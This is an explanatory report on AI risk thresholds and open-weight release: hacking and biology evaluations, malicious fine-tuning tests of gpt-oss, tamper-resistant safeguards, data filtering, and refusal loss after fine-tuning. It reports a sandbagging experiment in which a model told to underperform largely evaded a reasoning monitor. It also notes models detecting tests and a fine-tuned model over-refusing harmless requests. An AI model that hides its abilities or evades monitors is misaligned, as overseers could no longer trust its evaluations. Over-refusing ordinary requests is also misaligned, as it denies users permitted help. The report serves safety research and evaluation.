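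OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser in a laboratory. They supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

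Classifying Astra as Critical still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI described success against two. Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's decision was nevertheless sensible, because treating Astra as Critical by mistake would mainly cause delay and extra safeguards.

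It is getting harder to show that a model lacks a given capability. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that being confident of this was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, rather than relying on that judgement alone.

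### Why open weights have to pass without safeguards

The safeguards that high tiers require work only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic's original plan for ASL-3 had four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A person with a private copy can avoid all four. OpenAI's approach to biology fails in the same way, because nobody can interrupt an attacker who asks many follow-up questions on his own computer. Both companies also require protections against theft of the weights, which serve no purpose if the developer has already released the weights to everyone.

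Ordinary refusals don't survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Unless a developer builds safeguards that do, a model is suitable for open release under these schemes only if it falls below the threshold with no safeguards at all. OpenAI applied this standard to gpt-oss in 2025, and published the weights after concluding that the model stayed below the High threshold even when OpenAI's own staff had retrained it as an attacker would.

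Uncertain test results are also harder to deal with when the weights are public. Anthropic could release Opus 4 despite its doubts because it could add filters and remove them later if they proved unnecessary. A developer that wants to publish weights can't do this, so it has to delay the release, offer the model only as a hosted service, or accept the risk permanently.

GLM-5.3 would probably rate High for hacking under OpenAI's definition. A model qualifies if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations, and testers found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos at writing exploits. OpenAI's framework would require strong safeguards around such a model, but Z.ai published the weights after a two-week delay.

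### What open-weight developers have published

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. The companies that release them have published very different policies.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, comes closest to a rule for open release, and OpenAI drew on it when choosing which dangers to track. Meta said it would not release a model that reached its high-risk threshold unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing one that reached its critical threshold. But Özcan and colleagues report that Meta then released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Meta had followed its rule.

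Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its more capable Gemini models. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said it had tested whether people could misuse the model to make harmful substances and had found a low risk. A statement this brief is better than nothing, but it gives outsiders little to examine.

Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment takes account of a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The last two are hard to predict for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it decides what to use it for and which tools to connect it to.

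In China, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes open-weight models, issued a framework in July 2025 with red lines that models should not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in the journal Nature that September, but these mostly measured how often the model gave harmful answers rather than its tier. The French company Mistral had a policy for moderating requests to its models but, according to Özcan and colleagues, no further testing of dangerous capabilities.

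### Companies that revise their own rules

A common objection to safety levels is that companies write their own rules and can change them when the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of the policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards.

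Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment in February 2026. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't promise to take the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This could be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead in developing a model that could automate AI research and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

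OpenAI has also revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which no longer covers the danger that models could persuade people on a large scale. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company decided to handle this danger through other policies. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework said only that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

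OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so there was no publicly announced period in which the rule would have required a halt. In the preceding weeks, when a Critical rating was still only a possibility, the company continued some development under tighter controls. However, it also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

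Revisions can also be improvements. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of automated AI research because the threshold was hard to measure, and it publishes a record of its changes. Readers can use such a record to see whether a company corrected a poor definition or lowered its standards just as a model was about to reach the threshold.

### Tests that stop working

Proxy tests saturate, which means that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify High hacking ability and is considering retiring two of its four High tests for biology. Saturation matters less for a company that already applies High safeguards to all its leading models. It matters more for an open-weight developer that needs to show its model is below the threshold, because a saturated test may flag a model that could not really help a novice.

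Badly designed tests can mislead as well. In one biology test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without stating that exactly one would. Some early versions of its models inferred this from a label in the computer system that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since decided to retire the test.

Models may also notice when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might then deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all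 of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes.

OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But a developer that relies on a low score to rule out a danger needs to know that the model was trying. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a pessimistic estimate of what the model could do.

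## Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who has trained away its refusals. The most direct way to find out is to remove the refusals in private and test the resulting model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, because anyone can alter the model after release.

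### Why refusal scores mislead

A refusal score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model declines. Developers usually measure it on the version they intend to release, which makes sense for a hosted model because customers can use only that version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the score is useful for an open-weight model too. But it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could get from the weights.

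Suppose safety training has taught two models to decline 98 out of 100 dangerous biology questions, but one knows a great deal about pathogens and the other knows almost nothing. Once someone trains the refusals away, the first will give expert advice and the second will give confident nonsense. The developer can't see this difference in their identical refusal scores, and can only find it before release with a test that refusals don't affect.

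A developer that raises a model's refusal score from 98 to 99.9 per cent makes the published version safer for ordinary users, but an attacker who retrains the model to remove the refusals ends up with the same abilities as before.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss in August 2025, when it released the model. Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it would extend what people could already do in biology and hacking. They also asked how much a stronger effort could raise the model's scores, and how easily outsiders could make that effort after release.

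The researchers began with a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, which refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, as a well-funded expert might. They left out AI research, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap. OpenAI did not share the retrained weights and described the training only in outline.

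The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both biology and hacking. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after this training, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was also below High. To estimate what the release would add to the abilities of existing open-weight models, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three such models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

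### What the biology tests found

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. One had multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and another asked for long written answers on the same subject. The other two were about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. For the newer one, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

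| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

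The retrained model did better than human experts on the long written answers, which the published version had refused to give. Retraining was much less effective at teaching it to correct errors in published laboratory procedures. It still did worse than the experts, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for this skill. This weakness matters for novices, who often fail at the laboratory work.

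Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level that the published gpt-oss model reached without retraining.

The SecureBio results are less reassuring than OpenAI's own. If retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, it was only as far below the High threshold as o3 was. OpenAI had recently treated another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far above the company's best models.

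### What the hacking tests found

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and the score was still lower than o3's.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out several steps of an attack in the right order. It rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected that a human professional could solve all five. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent, so the results don't show which came closest to completing an attack unaided.

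Removing the refusals made no difference to hacking performance, because the published gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks. Web access hardly helped either, since the retrained model did not browse 74 per cent of the time and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent of cases. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the score, but none added more than four percentage points.

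An attacker can also simply let a model try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice, a model that fails once is likely to repeat its mistake. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by raising *k* to a power, α:

> Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

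If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), an attacker would need about 27 independent attempts for a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If α were 0.5, repeated attempts would help much less, and the attacker would need about 730.

When OpenAI fitted this formula to the scores for gpt-oss, it estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. The figure is rough because it comes from extending a curve. A patient attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts on his own computer, but on a company's live network, hundreds of failures would give defenders many chances to notice him.

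### What the study may have missed

The researchers may not have found the limit of what gpt-oss could do. Their training dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't try to add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so the scores could overstate or understate a model's ability to do the real task.

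OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models as their developers had released them. If OpenAI had retrained these rival open-weight models in the same way, some would probably have scored higher and the lead of gpt-oss would have shrunk. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added, which is a safer error for a developer than understating it. However, it provides little evidence of how dangerous the rivals could become.

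Wallace and colleagues also warned that successive releases could gradually bring open-weight models to the High threshold, even if no single release made a clear jump. They expected that even small open models might reach it if progress continued. GLM-5.3 has probably now reached that level in hacking. A developer that repeated OpenAI's test on such a model and applied the same standard would have to keep the weights private.

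### The safety gap grows with size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability safeguards hide in models of different sizes. They tested open-weight models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

The researchers estimated each model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of knowledge questions it answered correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is the difference between a model's score with safeguards removed and its score with them intact. In the example below, the knowledge scores are close to those of the smallest and largest Llama-3 models on biology questions, and the compliance rates are invented.

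| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 55% | 85% |
| Compliance with safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Dangerous capability with safeguards | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Compliance without safeguards | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, models complied with up to 95 per cent, though their knowledge barely changed. With safeguards, most of the Llama-3 models scored below 0.05 for dangerous capability whatever their size, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the largest model about as harmless as the smallest. Without safeguards, larger models scored higher, and the gap between scores with and without safeguards widened with size in both model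 families.

The measure is crude. Each knowledge question had four possible answers, so random guessing would get about a quarter right, which makes small models look more dangerous than they are. The questions were also harmless in themselves, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous ones. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist retraining. But the basic result is easy to explain, because larger models contain more knowledge and refusals hide it without removing it.

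### What tampering reveals that prompts do not

Instead of retraining a model to check for a dangerous ability, a developer might try many clever prompts and, if none draws the ability out, conclude that the model may not have it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this idea on 65 versions of a Llama-3 model with eight billion weights. In each version, someone had tried to make the model forget biology that could be misused.

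The researchers tried to recover the lost knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and six altered the model's weights or its internal calculations. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt.

Testing a model only with prompts can miss knowledge that tampering recovers. In one case, the original model answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly. The researchers rated each method on how well it removed this knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities. After the highest-rated method, the model answered 26 per cent correctly, about what it would get by guessing. The best prompt raised this only to 28 per cent, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66 per cent.

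Testing a model with prompts shows only the minimum it can do, because nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that the possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) far outnumber the particles in the known universe. They compare tampering tests to engineers' practice of designing buildings to carry several times the expected load. Tampering tests usually come closer than prompts to showing the worst case, though a tester who isn't skilled enough can still miss an ability.

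The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from most of the team. Retraining did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Tampering results also helped predict how badly a model would do against the worst prompts, so these tests may be useful for closed models too. All 65 versions came from the same original model, though, and other models may behave differently.

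### Which developers have reported such tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

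Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. A developer may have run tests without reporting them, as Casper and colleagues point out, but people outside the company can't rely on tests they don't know about.

The survey covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't show what developers did in 2026. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They give the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice and mention completed safety evaluations, but they don't specify whether Z.ai retrained the model as an attacker would. Because Z.ai has endorsed such tests,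 outsiders have good reason to ask whether it ran one on GLM-5.3.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

If a safeguard could survive retraining, a developer could rely on it even after publishing the weights. Researchers usually measure this tamper resistance by the number of further training steps needed to restore a dangerous ability. Each step adjusts the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

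*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that first makes a model forget dangerous knowledge and then trains it so that the knowledge is harder to restore through fine-tuning. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the original tests made both fail. Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted brief retraining better than the other methods they tried, but it lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12, so few people would want to download it.

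Defences have continued to fail in outside tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that recent defences could be strong against retraining but weak against simpler, better-known attacks. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands of retraining steps, but in tests by other researchers the best have withstood around several hundred.

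Qi and colleagues still see some value in such defences, which may make some attacks harder. They advise stating exactly what a defence has withstood. Their example is a rating for household safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know how much protection to expect. A developer could likewise state which attacks a model resisted and for how long. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to make such claims easier to compare by providing shared tests of how harmful and how useful a model is after tampering.

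### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first searched for documents containing suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the other version, a small AI model checked some of the suspicious documents so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

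They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as the defences added to finished models could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, which is a practical advantage because businesses often fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

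These results were strong, but each attack run took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which a criminal group could easily afford to rent. Casper and colleagues suggest that collecting the right training material may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, although they say nobody knows how big.

Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models passages that contained the answers. The filtered models did well, so an attacker might get around the filter by connecting a model to a search engine. A further safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

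Giving the model the right passage may not help an attacker much, because anyone who can find the passage can read it without the model. Experts are better than beginners at searching for technical answers. Casper and colleagues think a model with broad knowledge might likewise search better than one with a gap in its knowledge, but they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would still offer some protection when a model has web access.

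Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove a model's ability across a whole scientific field, but is less effective against narrow topics or general habits such as using abusive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing a model's knowledge of software flaws would also stop it from helping people fix them.

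### What the 2026 research adds

Most leading AI companies now do at least basic filtering of training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Removing whole documents can waste useful material, since an otherwise harmless text may contain a few dangerous lines. More precise filtering might protect a model with less harm to its other abilities.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by suppressing a subject during pretraining, using medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Bringing their model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The model had only one billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model large enough to be dangerous.

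Other researchers have questioned whether filtering makes a model resist tampering at all. *Deep Ignorance* measured resistance by how slowly filtered and unfiltered models learned the biology that had been filtered out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that the speed of learning also depends on how a model's weights represent what it computes, so two models with the same information can respond very differently to further training. The researchers changed this representation in the unfiltered model and, with little effort, gave it the same apparent resistance as the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once we account for this.

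If this criticism is right, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are weak evidence that an attacker would have trouble restoring the knowledge. Filtering could still help, because a filtered model may know less when people first download it, but a developer shouldn't treat it as proof that the knowledge will stay out.

The dispute matters for specialised biology models too, because their developers rely heavily on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out data about many viruses. When the study began, nobody had tested how well this safeguard would withstand retraining in such models. Earlier research on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights had found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That is encouraging, but biology models may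 not follow the same pattern.

Better AI also helps attackers. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if an attacker has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance mostly makes the work more expensive. That can still stop a teenager or someone with a passing interest, but it offers much less protection against a well-funded group, or against anyone who downloads a version that such a group has already altered and shared.

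### The order of checks before release

The studies and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggest a sequence of checks for a developer that wants to publish a capable model. Each result affects what the developer should do next.

1. Before training, decide which dangerous material to leave out, and estimate how large the safety gap will be at the planned size. If it is likely to be large, this is the best time to change the plan, since removing knowledge later is difficult.
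2. Test the version intended for release. If it often helps with harmful requests, improve its refusals. A good result supports ordinary use, but is no reason to skip the remaining checks.
3. Remove the refusals in private and measure the model's dangerous abilities. If it reaches a threshold that calls for strong safeguards, the developer should not publish the weights, because those safeguards won't survive.
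4. Retrain the model in the most worrying fields and give it useful tools, as a capable attacker would. A score well below the threshold after a serious effort is evidence for release. If the score is close to the threshold, the developer should assume that somebody else could push it higher.
5. Compare the retrained model with the best models people can already get, ideally after retraining those as well. A small difference suggests a small marginal risk, but the developer still has to consider the absolute risk.
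6. If the case for release depends on a safeguard in the weights, let other people try to break it. If they succeed cheaply, leave it out of the case.
7. Give outside auditors full access to the weights, so that they can repeat the tampering tests. If they get higher scores than the developer did, use theirs.

Not every developer needs to spend as much on this testing as OpenAI did. The framework recommends simpler tests for models well below the frontier, which is reasonable if similar models are already available. For example, a university publishing a small Welsh translation model shouldn't need a seven-figure budget to show that the model can't design a pathogen.

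Z.ai and Concordia AI then sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways for people to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to approved researchers or through a hosted service |
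| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The most important part of this scheme is that a developer can put a model in the green zone only if its altered versions are acceptable, as well as the official one. The framework also recommends stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, so the same model might be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

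The yellow zone is easier to abuse. Releasing a model to a few security companies first can give them time to fix flaws, and may reveal problems that the developer missed. But if the retrained model was too dangerous to publish at the start, publishing it a few weeks later is acceptable only if something has changed, such as the defences of likely victims. Otherwise, the developer should keep access restricted.

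The checks also go out of date. Under the framework, developers should test again after any important change to the training, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. New evidence can move a model into the red zone after its release, when the developer can do little more than warn likely victims and ask hosting sites to remove their copies.

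## Checking a fine-tuned version before sharing it

Most people who retrain an open-weight model did not build it. A university group might adapt one to read old court records, or a hotel-booking company might train one on its customers' messages. Neither wants to change how the model handles dangerous requests, but the extra training often removes some of its refusals, even though both may assume they will survive. The original developer can't see the new version, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the loss, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues point out in *SafeTune* (2026).

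A small company has both the original model and its own fine-tuned version, so it can compare the two. This costs much less than the malicious fine-tuning tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which a small company can't afford.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Much of their work was about deliberate attacks, but they also trained the models on popular datasets that contained nothing harmful. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), several of these datasets made the models answer significantly more harmful requests. The effect was smaller than that of a deliberate attack, but it meant customers could weaken a model's refusals without knowing it.

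*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety training during fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting. Training on a new task changes weights that older skills depend on, which can weaken those skills, including refusing harmful requests. An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. The researchers trained a model on harmless questions with answers written by people, then repeated the training with the model's own answers. The second version learned almost nothing new and lost far less of its safety training.

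Checking the training data for harmful content doesn't prevent fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that screening tools don't flag harmless examples, even those that weaken refusals.

### How common the loss is

Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each, and tested the results on 440 harmful requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the number of requests the models answered. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. With the same data and settings, one training run produced a model that answered 73 per cent of the requests, and another produced one that answered 82 per cent.

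Some of the same researchers later got more mixed results. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions. Safety usually fell early in training and then improved. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as the originals, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. The difference from the earlier study may be partly because this one mainly measured whether the answers were harmful, while the earlier one measured whether the models answered at all.

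*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes a case much like a small company's. The researchers trained several open models on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. The models firmly refused an average of 42.6 per cent of harmful requests before training and under 10 per cent afterwards. The loss was worst when the messages contained personal information, which gives a company another reason to remove customers' details before training.

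Studies of published models have also found losses in safety, though not in every model. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Many had improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two published medical models with their Qwen3 originals in Japanese conversations. The smaller model scored 4.50 for safety, down from 5.60 for its original, and the larger scored 4.85, down from 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical models as controllers for a robotic health attendant. One of them, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its original, while three others were less safe than theirs.

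In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared published versions of small Llama and Qwen models with the originals on 15 public tests. Three of their results show how much the changes in score can differ. Changes are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Version and purpose | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting hacking requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
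|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder, for programming | −13 | −16 | −9 | −17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for using software tools | +18 | +8 | −30 | −1 |
| CyberXP Agent, for assessing cyber threats | −2 | +16 | +10 | −10 |

On average, the Llama versions were 4.9 points worse at resisting harmful requests, while the Qwen versions were no worse. These averages don't describe typical published models, because the researchers picked the models by hand and included some that had been made unsafe on purpose. The other studies chose models for their subject or popularity, so we don't know what share of all published versions have weaker refusals. But this weakening is common enough, and hard enough to predict from a model's purpose, that anyone who shares a fine-tuned model should test for it.

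### Comparing the new version with the original

Suppose the hotel-booking company gives 400 harmful requests to the original model and to its own version, with the same instructions and settings. The original answers 16 of them (4 per cent) and the new version answers 36 (9 per cent). The difference is 5 percentage points, but another set of 400 requests would have given a slightly different figure. The company therefore calculates a 95 per cent interval, using a method that captures the true difference about 95 times in 100:

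> 95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is 0.04, *p*₂ is 0.09 and *n* is 400, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. Since it doesn't include zero, chance in which requests the company chose is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The true loss could still be quite small, or the new version could be answering three times as many harmful requests as the original.

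The formula is for models tested on separate sets of requests. Because both models received the same requests, the company can get a more precise result by counting those on which they differed. If the new version answered 26 that the original refused, and refused 6 that the original answered, the interval narrows to about 2.3 to 7.7 points.

The company should also read those 26 answers, because the loss matters less if most of them are rude jokes about politicians than if they explain how to find out which hotel a former girlfriend is staying in.

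Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time. Fraser and colleagues saw this when they tested individual models five times each, and the variation was generally larger after fine-tuning. Running the test several times is therefore worthwhile. The company should also test the exact file it plans to share, because a compressed copy or a model from another training run may behave differently.

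Suppose the company writes 300 requests about the danger that worries it most, a stalker looking for a guest, and the new version refuses all of them. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model will always refuse. If the model answered 1 per cent of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test rules out only answer rates above about 1 per cent. A model that answered one request in 200 would pass the test 22 per cent of the time, and would then give about 50 harmful answers for every 10,000 requests from stalkers.

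Small tests give much less certain results. Fraser and colleagues used the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm. A model that refuses all ten requests of one kind might still answer up to 26 per cent of similar ones. A test like this can reveal a general loss of refusals, but it gives little information about any one kind of harm.

### Harmless requests and real conditions

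A model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the version fine-tuned to use software tools, resisted harmful requests much better than the original model, but its acceptance of harmless ones fell by 30 points. Testing only harmful requests would have shown a clear improvement and missed that drop.

The booking company should also try harmless requests that contain alarming words or look suspicious, such as "How do I kill the lights in my room?" or a request to keep a surprise party secret from another guest. It should report these results separately. *SafeTune*, a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, leaves refusals of harmless requests out of its main score so that an overcautious model doesn't look safer.

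The tests should also match how people will use the model. If the company has guests in Lisbon and Warsaw, it should test in Portuguese and Polish, because refusals can weaken in one language but not another. It should test long conversations too. In *JMedEthicBench*, some specialised medical models had low safety scores by the third turn of a conversation, so testing them only with single questions might have made them look safer than they were.

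Instructions can also affect the result. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests. This made the comparison fair, but someone who downloads a model may leave such instructions out, so the company should test it both with and without them. If the model will be able to search bookings or send emails, the company should also test it with those tools connected, using invented guests, because a model that refuses to describe how to find someone might still look up their room number.

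### Whether the new data added dangerous skill

Comparing refusals doesn't show whether the model's help has become more useful to an attacker. Booking messages are unlikely to teach a model anything dangerous. But if a company trains a model on reports about software flaws or detailed laboratory procedures, it should test the model's skills in that area before and after training.

A company can test the fine-tuned version with harmless questions that require similar knowledge to harmful tasks, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows. If the new version does much better than the original, the company should ask a specialist whether the improvement would help an attacker. In that case, it also can't rely on the original developer's assessment, because the developer tested a model without the new skill.

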